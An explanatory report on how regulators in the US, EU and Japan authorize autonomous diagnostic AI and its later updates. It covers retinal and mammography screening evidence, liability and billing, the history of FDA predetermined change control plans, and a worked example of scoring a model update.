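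No statute prevents a company from filing a De Novo request for an autonomous chest X-ray reader, but the evidence required is a more likely obstacle. A retinal program checks for one slowly progressing disease, whereas reporting a chest X-ray as normal means ruling out dozens of conditions, some of which can kill within hours. The software would also have to be safe enough to replace radiologists, who already read nearly every X-ray, whereas many people with diabetes would get no eye examination that year without a retinal program.

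### Unread normal images in Europe

European authorities have allowed software to replace a human reader for images that look normal. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the certification a device needs for sale in the European Union, for a program that reports on chest X-rays that show no abnormality. On September 2, 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced the first such certification in breast screening.

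European screening programs usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and around 97% of the images turn out to be normal. When Vara's software classifies an examination as clearly normal, it reports the result without a radiologist looking at the images. It sends all other examinations to at least one radiologist. The software therefore cannot report a possible cancer on its own, and the only mistake it can make alone is to report a cancer as normal. It may be used this way only in organized population screening, not for women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

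The main study offers weaker evidence for that authority than its results suggest, because radiologists were still reading the images. The study, which Vara paid for, covered more than 460,000 women in Germany between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists found more cancers with the software's support than in standard double reading, according to MedTech Dive. Constantin points out that the study tested a different mode from the one now certified. A program that helps readers find more cancers may well be good at picking out normal images, but the study didn't measure what happens when nobody checks those images.

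Vara attributes the certification largely to ATMON, a system that monitors the software after release. At each site, ATMON tracks the equipment, the cancer detection rate and the rate at which women are called back, and it returns the site to full radiologist reading if the figures move outside set limits. The company presents this as its way to meet the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement for high-risk systems. That requirement doesn't apply yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or later, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

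The six special controls for retinal software in the United States contain nothing comparable. They require a protocol about changes to the product, but no continuing check on whether an unchanged product still works as cameras and patients change. ATMON, however, can be slow to reveal missed cancers. If the software wrongly clears a mammogram, the cancer may be found only when the woman notices a lump or returns for her next screening, which in Germany is two years later. A fall in the detection rate would give an earlier warning, but probably not if only a handful of cases were missed at one site.

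The legal route differs too. According to Zhang and colleagues, EU rules place diagnostic software in class IIa, IIb or III based on how much harm a wrong decision could do, and private "notified bodies" review it rather than a single agency like the FDA. Vara's product is in class IIb. The company doesn't expect screening programs to adopt autonomous triage immediately, since national guidelines would have to permit it, so there are no results from routine use.

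### Results in use

There has been more time to collect such results for retinal screening. Most of the studies measure whether more people get examined, which is what autonomous screening was meant to achieve.

The study with the strongest design is the ACCESS trial, which Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. They randomized 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes at a university clinic. One group had an autonomous AI eye examination during their ordinary diabetes visit. The other received a referral to an eye doctor and a scripted explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the 83 people in the other group.

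The clinic took the pictures while the patients were already there, which largely explains the 100% result. The gap shows how many people miss a test that requires a separate appointment, and any reliable test at the clinic would have closed most of it. The follow-up rate is more informative. The software gave 25 of the 81 patients an abnormal result, and even with that specific reason to go, only 16 of the 25 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor.

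Many of those 25 were probably false alarms. *The SEE Study* (Wolf, Liu and colleagues, 2021), conducted earlier at the same center, compared the software with retina specialists in 310 young people. Specificity was 79%, against almost 90% in the adult trial, which fits the finding that shiny young retinas can look diseased. At that rate, about 17 of 81 healthy young people would test positive. Sensitivity was 86%, but there were only seven cases, of which the software detected six. Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the software, co-wrote both studies.

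The best evidence on uptake among adults comes from a before-and-after comparison. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity in underserved populations* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 17,000 patients at Johns Hopkins primary care sites, some of which adopted autonomous screening. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of patients with a yearly eye test rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the adopting sites than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the adopting sites and fell slightly at the others. The sites weren't chosen at random, and the pandemic began during the period, so some of the difference may have other causes. Still, the 7.6-point difference, measured across a health system, is a more realistic guide to what a clinic can expect than the 78-point gap in ACCESS.

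The 2023 clinic-productivity trial, led by Abràmoff, tested whether the software saves specialists' time at an eye clinic in Bangladesh. It randomized 105 clinic days rather than individual patients. On days with the AI, people with a negative result could finish their visit without seeing the specialist. Specialists completed 1.59 patient visits an hour on those days and 1.14 on the others, a gain of about 40%. The trial counted completed visits, so it cannot show whether the people who left without seeing a specialist were better or worse off.

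Independent tests of accuracy are rarer and less favorable. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems*, ran seven algorithms from five companies on retinal images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The study anonymized the algorithms, so readers can't match the figures to particular products, and some images came from cameras that weren't on the products' labels. Still, such a wide range on the same images is a good reason to test each product on each camera.

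Image quality can also suffer outside a trial. Google placed a retinal system (not FDA-authorized) in clinics in Thailand where nurses took the pictures, often in rooms that weren't dark enough. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images. In the US trials, only 1% to 4% of patients or eyes ended without a result, but that was after retakes and eye drops, which a busy clinic may not have time for.

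There are almost no official reports of harm. The FDA life-cycle record for the device type lists one adverse-event report, from 2025, about glaucoma and raised eye pressure, neither of which the software screens for. Having so few reports is weak evidence of safety, because clinics can't report missed cases they never learn about.

None of these studies followed patients long enough to see whether screening saved anyone's sight. Most other AI devices also lack data on patient outcomes. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices with FDA authorization, only three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmission, and only 34 were linked to any registered prospective trial.

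### Who answers for a wrong result, and who pays

A radiologist who misses a tumor while using an assistive program is the obvious person to hold responsible. A family doctor who passes on an autonomous program's result did not make the diagnosis and may lack the training to notice that it is wrong. Digital Diagnostics therefore accepts liability for its software's performance.

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, for example by carrying insurance and writing the liability into their contracts. The policy holds that developers are best placed to manage this liability. Part of the argument is that liability gives the developer, the only party that can fix the algorithm, a reason to do so. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose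 members license and discipline doctors, placed more responsibility on the user. It said a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The error is the maker's if the software clears a patient who has retinopathy, and the clinic's if the software flags a patient and the clinic never arranges the referral. Responsibility is harder to assign when a clinic screens someone the label excludes, such as a pregnant woman or a teenager, because the maker could reasonably argue that its promise doesn't cover such use.

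A company's promise to accept liability is also a private commitment. The FDA wrote in its clearance letter for AEYE-DS that its device center "does not evaluate information related to contract liability warranties". A company could therefore withdraw the promise, or narrow it in the next contract, without affecting its authorization.

Arranging payment took longer than authorization. US clinics bill for services using CPT codes, which the American Medical Association maintains, and none covered eye examinations in which no doctor reads the image. A code for these examinations, 92229, took effect in January 2021, almost three years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR. Medicare at first let its regional contractors set the price, then set a national rate the following year.

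The billing code gives primary care clinics a reason to buy a camera, since they can now charge for an examination they used to send elsewhere. Health plans also have a reason to favor the screening. Optometry Times (2024), citing an AEYE press release, reports that it counts toward HEDIS, a set of quality scores on which US health plans compete. One of those scores is the share of members with diabetes who have had an eye examination. Both incentives reward completed examinations, regardless of whether the result was right or the patient saw a specialist afterwards.

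Adoption has still been slow. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined 11 billion billing records from January 2018 to June 2023. Only two uses of AI, for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy, had passed 10,000 claims. For comparison, tens of millions of Americans have diabetes and should have their eyes checked regularly. Use of medical AI was also concentrated in richer, urban areas with university hospitals, where patients already have the best access to specialists.

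### What it took to widen a system's authority

Since 2018, the retinal systems have gained compatible cameras, a new type of finding and better software for clinic staff. The FDA cleared each change through a new 510(k), and none was granted on the basis of good results in use.

Even a change of camera can require substantial evidence. Innolitics' *EyeArt v2.2.0 (K223357)* reports that Eyenuk ran a study of 246 people to add the Topcon camera and replace the module that checks image quality. Sensitivity for more than mild disease was 94.4% with the new camera and 95.9% with the old. The review took 226 days, according to the public database entry *K223357 EyeArt v2.2.0*. AEYE's handheld camera required two trials and a 106-day review, though the algorithm hadn't changed.

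Eyenuk's 2020 application included a "change protocol" to allow for updates and improvements, in line with the special control on later technical changes. The company still needed a second submission for the camera and the quality module. According to FDA records, the agency did not authorize a predetermined change control plan with the 2020 clearance or with the later EyeArt and AEYE-DS clearances.

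The group of patients eligible for EyeArt became smaller between 2020 and 2023. The 2020 indications covered adults who had not previously been diagnosed with more than mild retinopathy, so a clinic could use it on someone with known mild disease. The 2023 indications exclude anyone previously diagnosed with retinopathy, as does the IDx-DR label.

The age limit is the clearest test of whether success in use leads the FDA to extend a label. ACCESS enrolled only people under 22, who were too young for the label of the software it used, and produced the most striking screening result of any trial in the field. But Digital Diagnostics has no clearance on the list after June 2022, two years before the trial appeared, and iPredict-DR's 2026 summary still describes patients aged 22 or older. The lower specificity in young people is a reason for the FDA to want a separate accuracy study before it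 extends the label.

Routine use doesn't produce the kind of evidence that the FDA asks for. To calculate sensitivity, someone has to examine the patients the software cleared as carefully as those it flagged. A trial pays a reading center to do that. In an ordinary clinic, patients with a negative result aren't screened again for a year, so the clinic's records show how many people it screened and referred but not how many cases the software missed.

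## Where did the idea of approving future changes in advance come from?

A locked model stays the same between releases, but the pictures and patients change. Clinics buy new cameras. Screening programs reach people who are younger, or have milder disease, than the people in the trial. Doctors start treating a disease earlier, so the eyes they photograph show different damage. These changes can reduce the model's accuracy, a problem often called drift, even if the software contains no error.

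A successful screening program can cause drift. In its first year it finds many patients with advanced retinopathy, who then leave the screened group because the labels exclude people already diagnosed. The remaining cases are mostly new and mild, and the software is more likely to miss mild cases. Suppose the software catches 95% of advanced cases and 75% of early ones. If half of the first year's cases are advanced, its sensitivity is 85%. If only a fifth are advanced the next year, its sensitivity falls to 79%, even though the software hasn't changed.

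A maker that noticed the fall in performance could retrain the model on recent pictures, but a significant improvement would need a new 510(k). That could mean another study and months of review, as it did when Eyenuk added a camera. Leaving the model alone was often easier, and AEYE kept its detection algorithm unchanged when it added a handheld camera. Makers also have reasons besides regulation to leave a model alone, since retraining costs money and is unnecessary if the model still works. But by 2019 the FDA had conceded that its traditional system "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies".

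### The 2019 proposal

The idea comes from the FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. It proposed letting a company submit a plan for later changes with its first application. One part of the plan, the "pre-specifications", would list the changes the company expected to make. The FDA described this as drawing a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other part, the "algorithm change protocol", would specify the data and procedures for making each change safely.

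A company that kept within both parts would only have to record the change in its own files. If a change went beyond them but kept the same intended use, the FDA might carry out a "focused review" of a revised plan.

Before its 2019 paper, the FDA had reviewed change plans for several gene-sequencing tests that came through the De Novo route. It had also begun asking AI companies for protocols on later algorithm changes, according to Hogan Lovells' *An intelligent approach for regulating medical device AI* (2019). The IDx-DR protocol of 2018 fits that description. In its own paper, the FDA turned these one-off arrangements into a general proposal.

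The FDA also proposed more than it later adopted. The paper covers changes to a program's performance, its inputs, and, in some cases, its intended use. For example, a program authorized to identify early signs of a disease might improve under its plan until it could serve as an aid to definitive diagnosis. A company might also plan to extend a program to a new group of patients. The FDA ruled out large jumps in risk, so a company could not use the plan for a program managing scar healing to add melanoma diagnosis. Still, such a plan would have let a company expand its software's role without a new application. In the final guidance, the FDA generally confines plans to changes within the existing intended use, as Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change*.

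In return for this freedom, the FDA expected companies to monitor their software in use and to report periodically on updates and performance. It warned that the approach "may require additional statutory authority to implement fully", and gave a similar warning about the new reports.

### The first authorized plans

The FDA approved a product with a change plan without waiting for that authority. On February 7, 2020, ten months after the discussion paper, it granted a De Novo request for Caption Guidance, one of the first AI products with such a plan authorized. The software, from Caption Health (previously Bay Labs), helps a nurse or other non-specialist take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It shows the user how to move the probe and records a clip automatically when the picture is good enough.

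The decision summary in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance* describes a trial in which eight nurses with no training in heart ultrasound each scanned 30 patients. Cardiologists judged 98.8% of the examinations good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The figure for the right ventricle was 92.5%.

Caption Guidance was a fairly safe product for trying out a change plan because it doesn't diagnose anything, and a qualified professional has to interpret every picture. If an update made the guidance worse, the likely result would be a picture that an expert could recognize as poor, whereas an update that made IDx-DR worse could send patients home with a false all-clear.

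The plan lets Caption Health improve its algorithms under a protocol, with bench tests and "limited, feasibility-level clinical testing". That is much less evidence than the nurse trial provided. The FDA's summary mentions acceptance criteria for the changes but does not give them, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

With the grant, the FDA also created a new device type for ultrasound guidance software. One of the special controls for that type requires every later maker to write a change protocol. The wording largely repeats the 2018 control for retinal software, which required makers to define when they would return to the FDA. The new control adds that the protocol must include the metrics, acceptance criteria and analytical methods for testing the changes it covers, which the maker would make without returning to the FDA.

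Caption Health still returned to the FDA within weeks. In April 2020 the agency cleared an enhanced version with more guidance for users, a retuned quality meter and better automatic capture (Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*). The review took 24 days. Some of the changes affected how people use the software, such as letting them skip steps in a scan, so those changes probably fell outside a plan for algorithm improvements.

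In July the company filed again, this time to change only the plan; the software was identical to the version already on sale. The FDA cleared the submission in 63 days. According to the company's summary in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, the company would train, tune and lock every new version before release, and the plan did not allow algorithms to keep learning in the field. The discussion paper had promoted software that adapts in use, but this early plan covered ordinary updates by engineers.

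DiMe's *Caption Health's Regulatory Journey*, an industry case study, reports that Caption Health used its change control plan to move the software to new ultrasound machines and to optimize its algorithms without further submissions. The case study doesn't include the number of updates or any test results, so it is better evidence that the plan saved the company some filings than that the updates were good.

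In January 2021 the FDA published an action plan for AI software. One of the plan's main commitments was to develop the 2019 framework further. It also covered good machine learning practice and transparency for users.

### Certifying the company instead

Over the same years, the FDA was testing the more radical idea of certifying a developer and then reviewing its products more lightly. The Software Precertification pilot began in July 2017 with nine volunteers. FDA staff appraised each developer's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", using evidence such as complaints, software defects and how often it had to withdraw a release. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA's AI White Paper* (2019) suggested that the algorithm change protocol might serve as an alternative to precertification.

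The agency ended the pilot in September 2022. In FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), it explained that the approach was not practical under existing law, for several quite specific reasons:

- A federal paperwork law requires approval from the White House budget office before an agency puts identical requests for information to ten or more parties. The FDA therefore stopped at nine, and few devices were available to test.
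- It could not compel the volunteers to provide anything that the law did not already require. They cooperated, but the FDA found their information hard to combine into a consistent method.
- The pilot relied on the De Novo route, so special controls designed for a certified developer would have applied to uncertified competitors as well.

The FDA concluded that it needed new legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who felt vindicated, having warned early on that the agency lacked the authority.

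New powers would not have solved every problem with the appraisals. The FDA had begun them without fixed criteria, and the results were too vague to support decisions about devices. It also found that appraising an organization could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. This seems right for diagnostic AI in particular. A careful company can still train a model that does badly on a new camera, and testing the new version might reveal the problem beforehand, while the company's record of handling complaints would not.

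Under a change plan, the new version must still pass that test, but the FDA doesn't have to examine the result before release. The company runs the test and decides whether the new version has passed, so the plan still depends on trust in the company, as precertification did. Baumhardt notes that the FDA may refuse to clear a plan in a 510(k) if the manufacturer has a history of breaking the quality-system rules.

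### What Congress enacted

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve change plans but did not create a system for certifying companies. This authority comes from section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code *§ 360e–4*), which became law on December 29, 2022, as part of a large government spending bill.

The FDA may approve a plan for changes to a device with premarket approval that would otherwise need a supplemental application, or clear a plan for changes to a device with a 510(k) that would otherwise need a new 510(k). The company can then make any change "consistent with" the plan without filing either one. The provision covers all kinds of devices, including catheters and glucose meters. The word "may" in the provision leaves the decision to authorize a plan to the FDA.

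The main condition is that the device must remain safe and effective "without any change". A company therefore cannot get a weak product authorized by promising to improve it. For example, a retinal program that detects too few cases today cannot be authorized on the basis of a credible plan to retrain it next year.

This condition is hard to apply to models that drift. Congress treated planned changes as optional improvements to a device that is already good enough, but some models may need regular retraining just to stay good enough. A strict reading of the statute would not allow a plan for a device whose safety depends on its updates. A more generous reading would require only that the device be safe and effective as it stands when the FDA reviews it. The text does not make clear which reading is correct, and the question matters more for software whose performance declines quickly.

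A 510(k) device must also meet a second condition, that it "would remain substantially equivalent to the predicate". A manufacturer therefore can't use a plan to turn a device into one that would have failed the original comparison with the predicate.

Congress also allowed only the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan, to serve as a predicate, the basis for another company's 510(k). Suppose the FDA clears a program with a sensitivity of 87%, and the maker raises it to 92% through planned updates. A competitor still has to match only the 87% version. The rule puts less pressure on competitors to improve, but it also prevents them from using as their standard an updated version that got worse and that the FDA never saw. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that an updated version can become a predicate once it has its own clearance.

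The statute allows but does not oblige the FDA to require three things in a plan: labeling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not function as intended under the plan. It does not provide for the periodic reports on updates and performance that the FDA had wanted in 2019. Congress left the agency and the applicant to decide what data and type of test to use and how much loss of accuracy to accept.

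Section 515C does not mention the De Novo route, through which Caption Health had obtained authorization for its plan. For devices that take this route, the FDA relies on its general De Novo powers and expects to write special controls that may include requirements for the plan.

### Authority after the fact

Caption Health's plan was almost three years old when section 515C became law. The FDA did not mention the plan in its September 2020 clearance letter to the company, although the plan was the only reason for the submission. In its January 2025 letter to the company, the FDA stated that it had reviewed and cleared the plan, and cited section 515C as the reason the company need not file again.

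FDA officials have played down the difference, suggesting that Congress confirmed a power the agency already had. In the webinar recorded in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), Jessica Paulsen of the agency's device center said section 515C had "clarified" that changes under a plan need no further application. In slides, the FDA called the provision consistent with what it had been describing for several years.

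In 2022 Congress exempted planned changes "notwithstanding" the sections that require companies to file, which suggests that those sections would otherwise have applied. The FDA's definition of a plan supports the same reading, since it covers changes that would generally need a new submission. Before 2022 the agency could argue that its power to write special controls for a new device type included the power to accept a change protocol. That argument is reasonable for a De Novo device, but weaker for an ordinary 510(k) or a device with premarket approval, where Congress had required companies to file without such an exception.

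Nobody had much reason to test this in court, because the company gained from its plan and patients had no way of knowing about it. The legal risk fell mainly on the company, because a court that rejected the FDA's view could have found that the company was selling an unauthorized version. A small company with one friendly regulator may accept that risk, but an arrangement that carries it is a poor basis for an industry.

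The early plans show that a regulator can use its general powers to try advance approval with one willing applicant at a time, but not that it can build a whole system that way. The precertification pilot failed partly because the FDA needed to collect new information and treat some companies differently from others, and it could do neither without Congress. A change plan required less legal authority because the FDA still reviewed a particular device and a list of particular changes. The statute also now sets limits that the FDA can't waive, such as the condition that the device be safe and effective without the changes.

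### The guidance

Congress left the details open, and the FDA filled them in through guidance, which does not legally bind the agency or companies. The FDA issued a draft on April 3, 2023, and a final version on December 4, 2024. Both recommend that a plan describe the changes, their likely benefits and risks, and the method for making and testing them. Companies may still file for each change as before instead of using a plan.

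Most comments on the draft asked for clarification, for example about which kinds of application can include a plan, and some asked the FDA to allow more types of change. The agency answered many questions but kept the main policy. Baumhardt found the broader title the most noteworthy difference, because the final version covers all AI-enabled software, while the draft covered only machine learning. In August 2024 the agency also published a separate draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, which covers devices of every kind.

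The FDA reissued the AI guidance on August 18, 2025, apparently with few substantive changes. The FDA page for the new version lists no changes and describes the same three-part plan for the same three routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes a decision flowchart and example scenarios that were also in the December version.

Change plans have since entered the regulations. In an order published in June, the FDA (2026) classified "radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan" as a class II device type. The type originated with another Caption Health product, which estimates how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The company had filed the De Novo request for it in September 2022, again before section 515C existed. The FDA's definition makes the planned changes part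 of the device's design specifications, so a later device without a plan would presumably not fit the type.

### Rules outside the United States

Japan passed its law before it authorized plans. A December 2019 amendment to its device law created a procedure for confirming change plans, which took effect on September 1, 2020, more than two years before section 515C. *Handling Application for Confirming Change Plans for Medical Devices*, from the health ministry (MHLW), sets out the procedure. The scheme, known as IDATEN, covers changes to a device's size, components and performance. MHLW slides also list improving diagnostic accuracy with data collected after a product goes on sale, the case most relevant to AI.

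A Japanese company has to check that a change produced the predetermined result, and it gives the authorities advance notice of the change. A US company with a plan normally documents the change only in its own records. Japan's regulator therefore learns of each update without reviewing it from the beginning, though this adds some paperwork. In April 2025 the Japanese review agency, PMDA, announced in *Disclosure of Information Related to the Application for Confirmation* (2025) that it would also publish a list of products with confirmed plans.

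In October 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator agreed on five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. The principles have no legal force, and a plan that the FDA has authorized doesn't permit any change in Canada or the UK. But the principles make it easier for a company to write one plan that all three regulators will recognize.

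The European Union included a similar idea in its AI Act, which reaches well beyond medicine. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, the EU's check before sale, after any "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act therefore expressly allows for software that learns in use, whereas Caption Health's plan excluded it. The high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is little record of how this rule works in practice.

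The AI Act also does not exempt device makers from EU device law, which requires a notified body to approve changes that could affect a certified device's safety or performance. A retrained diagnostic model could therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still need approval under device law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to device law, so that a manufacturer could agree on future changes with its notified body beforehand.

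## What does a predetermined change control plan contain, and how is a change made under it?

A company submits a PCCP as a separate section of its marketing submission, with its own title and version number. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and its decision covers every change the plan lists. If problems with the plan remain unresolved, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorized. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the authorization letter gives the plan's title and version.

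A plan has three parts. The Description of Modifications lists the changes, the Modification Protocol sets out how the company will make, test and release each one, and the Impact Assessment covers their benefits and risks. The FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. According to *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025), it removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 text took its definition of AI from a 2023 executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on discrimination, so those passages are the most likely to have changed.

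### The list of changes

The Description of Modifications should list each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the company expects afterwards. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the company can test. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, because it could cover anything from a few new training images to a different kind of network.

The company should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will carry out the updates, and whether every clinic will get the same version. If each clinic gets its own version, no single set of test results describes them all. Patients may depend on an automatic update before any engineer has looked at it. For these updates, the FDA suggests that companies set limits on how far the software can change.

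Consider an invented company that sells software for detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy in photographs from one camera, camera A. Its sensitivity is 87% and its specificity is 90%, counting every rejected examination as an error. The company wants advance approval for two changes:

- retraining the disease detector on new photographs from camera A, to catch more early disease
- adding a second camera, camera B, without changing the detector

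The second change would alter the indications for use, which name the camera. The FDA may accept this change in a plan, though it accepts few other changes to the indications.

### The Modification Protocol

The protocol has four components, and the FDA recommends that the company address all four for every change on the list.

**Data management** covers where the new images come from, which patients they show, and who decides whether each patient has the disease. The company must also divide the images into training data, tuning data for choosing among candidate models, and test data that the developers never see. The FDA says test data should generally come from different sites than the training and tuning data.

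If this component is vague, the company can make an update look good by choosing which patients to test it on, such as the more advanced cases seen at an eye hospital. Reusing the same test images is another risk, which the FDA asks companies to address. Suppose engineers test 20 retrained models that are no better than the original, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Tests on the same images are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a company that releases the best of 20 models can easily mistake luck for improvement.

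**Retraining practices** cover which parts of the software may change, how the engineers will retrain them, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a measured drift in the data, or a date. If the engineers also want to change the network's architecture, for example by adding layers, the company should justify each change. A protocol that permits retraining "as needed" gives the FDA little basis for judging whether the planned tests suit the new model.

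A trigger doesn't guarantee that patients will get a better version, because the FDA doesn't treat it as a deviation if a company chooses not to make a change that its plan permits. A company with a plan for retraining its model could therefore notice that the model had become less accurate and keep selling the old version without departing from the plan. Its ordinary duties to keep the device safe would still apply.

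**Performance evaluation** covers the study design, accuracy measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The company should compare each new version with the original and the previous one, and check functions that the update wasn't meant to affect. A promise that performance will be "maintained or improved" is too vague because it doesn't establish how large a loss counts as a failure or what happens if sensitivity rises while specificity falls.

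The company also has to decide how to treat missing results. IDx's new image-quality algorithm looked slightly better or slightly worse than the old one depending on whether rejected examinations counted as errors. If the protocol doesn't fix the main measure beforehand, a company could look at both figures and choose the better one.

**Update procedures** cover how the new version reaches clinics, what the company tells users, and how it will monitor for problems afterwards. The FDA asks whether users can decline an update and whether the company can restore the previous version. It also asks how the company will track wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events, including many of the errors a screening program is likely to make. If these procedures are vague, clinics may unknowingly run different versions, and the company may be unable to match a complaint to the version that caused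 it.

The FDA recommends a "traceability table" that links each change to the methods for all four components. Kathryn Drzewiecki, who leads the agency's digital health policy team, also recommended it at an industry meeting, according to RAPS's *Experts*. The example table below is for the invented retinal device. It does not come from a real plan, and its numbers are not FDA requirements.

| | Change 1: retrain the detector | Change 2: add camera B |
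|---|---|---|
| Data | New camera A photographs from 20 clinics for training and tuning. Test photographs of 2,000 patients from 10 other clinics, 600 of them with the disease | 1,000 patients from 10 clinics, 300 of them with the disease, photographed with both cameras at the same visit |
| Reference standard | Outside reading center, majority of three readers | Same |
| Retraining | Disease detector only, with the same architecture, after 10,000 new patients | None |
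| Test | Original, current and retrained versions analyze the same test photographs | The same software version analyzes photographs from both cameras |
| Acceptance criteria | Against the original: higher sensitivity, and specificity less than 3 points lower. Against the current version: neither measure 3 points or more lower | Against camera A: sensitivity less than 5 points lower and specificity less than 3 points lower. A usable result for at least 95% of patients |
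| Release | Engineers update five clinics, check them for 30 days, then update the rest. Users get the new accuracy figures, and the company keeps the old version ready | Operators complete training on camera B. The label adds the camera, and the company monitors rejected photographs separately for each camera |

In both columns, rejected examinations count as errors, and the whole 95% confidence interval for a difference must satisfy the criterion. The FDA's own hypothetical examples use letters in place of numbers, but the agency says a completed plan should include specific criteria whenever possible.

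### Scoring an update

Suppose the company is retraining the detector for the first time, so the current version is still the original. On the test photographs, the original detects the disease in 522 of the 600 patients who have it (87%), and the retrained version detects it in 540 (90%). The retrained version detects it in 30 patients the original missed, but misses 12 the original detected.

Because both versions analyze the same patients, the comparison depends on the patients about whom they disagree. If the new version is right and the old one wrong for *b* patients, and the reverse is true for *c* patients, then for *n* patients in total:

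difference = (b − c) ÷ n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For sensitivity, *b* is 30, *c* is 12 and *n* is 600. The difference is 3 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either way) of 0.9 to 5.1. The whole interval is above zero, so the new version passes.

Specificity falls from 90% to 88.5%. Among the 1,400 healthy patients, the new version correctly clears 35 whom the original flagged, but it wrongly flags 56 whom the original cleared. The difference is −1.5 points, with an interval from −2.8 to −0.2. The company set the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept, at 3 points, so the new version narrowly passes this test too.

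If the new version had wrongly flagged 63 of those patients instead of 56, the loss would have been 2 points, with an interval from −3.4 to −0.6. The version would have failed because the data could not have ruled out a true loss larger than the 3-point margin, even though the measured loss was smaller. A larger test set would narrow the interval, so the company has to fix both the margin and the number of patients beforehand.

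The choice of margin depends partly on how many extra false alarms are acceptable for patients in return for finding more cases. If 10% of 1,000 people screened have the disease, the update in this example would find about 3 more cases and raise about 14 more false alarms. That may be a good trade-off when a false alarm leads only to an eye appointment. By authorizing the plan, the FDA accepts such trade-offs in advance.

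### The Impact Assessment

In the Impact Assessment, the company compares the original device with a separate version for each change, containing only that change. It describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias against some group of patients, and explains how the planned tests would control those risks. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is.

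For the invented device, this exercise would reveal a gap in the table. Once camera B is on sale, the company could still retrain the detector using only photographs from camera A. The new version could meet every criterion for Change 1 yet be less accurate than the previous version at clinics that use camera B. The company should therefore add a condition that every later version pass on photographs from both cameras.

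The assessment should also cover the rest of the device. For example, a retrained detector might be more accurate but so much slower that staff send patients home before the result appears.

### From a new version to a release

When a new version is ready, the company first checks that the plan lists the change, then that the company followed the protocol and the new version met the acceptance criteria. If so, it records the change and its analysis in its own files and releases the update without a new marketing submission.

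The FDA expects those files to contain the information the company would otherwise have generated and submitted for review. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the December guidance does not explain how the FDA's design control rules apply to changes made under a plan. Companies have to work that out within their own quality systems.

If the plan doesn't list the change, the ordinary rules apply. The maker of the retinal software could fix a security flaw without a submission, as it could without a plan. If it wanted the software to detect glaucoma too, it would have to file a submission, however well the new function performed.

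A listed change can also require a new submission if the company cannot follow the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model for a group of patients named in the plan. It has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, and the FDA concludes that the company needs a new submission. The retinal company would face the same problem if its reading center closed and it asked local eye doctors to grade the photographs. Even if the new detector were excellent, the company would not have tested it in the way the FDA authorized. Departures from the protocol usually lead to a new submission because the plan, by definition, contains changes that would generally have needed one without the plan.

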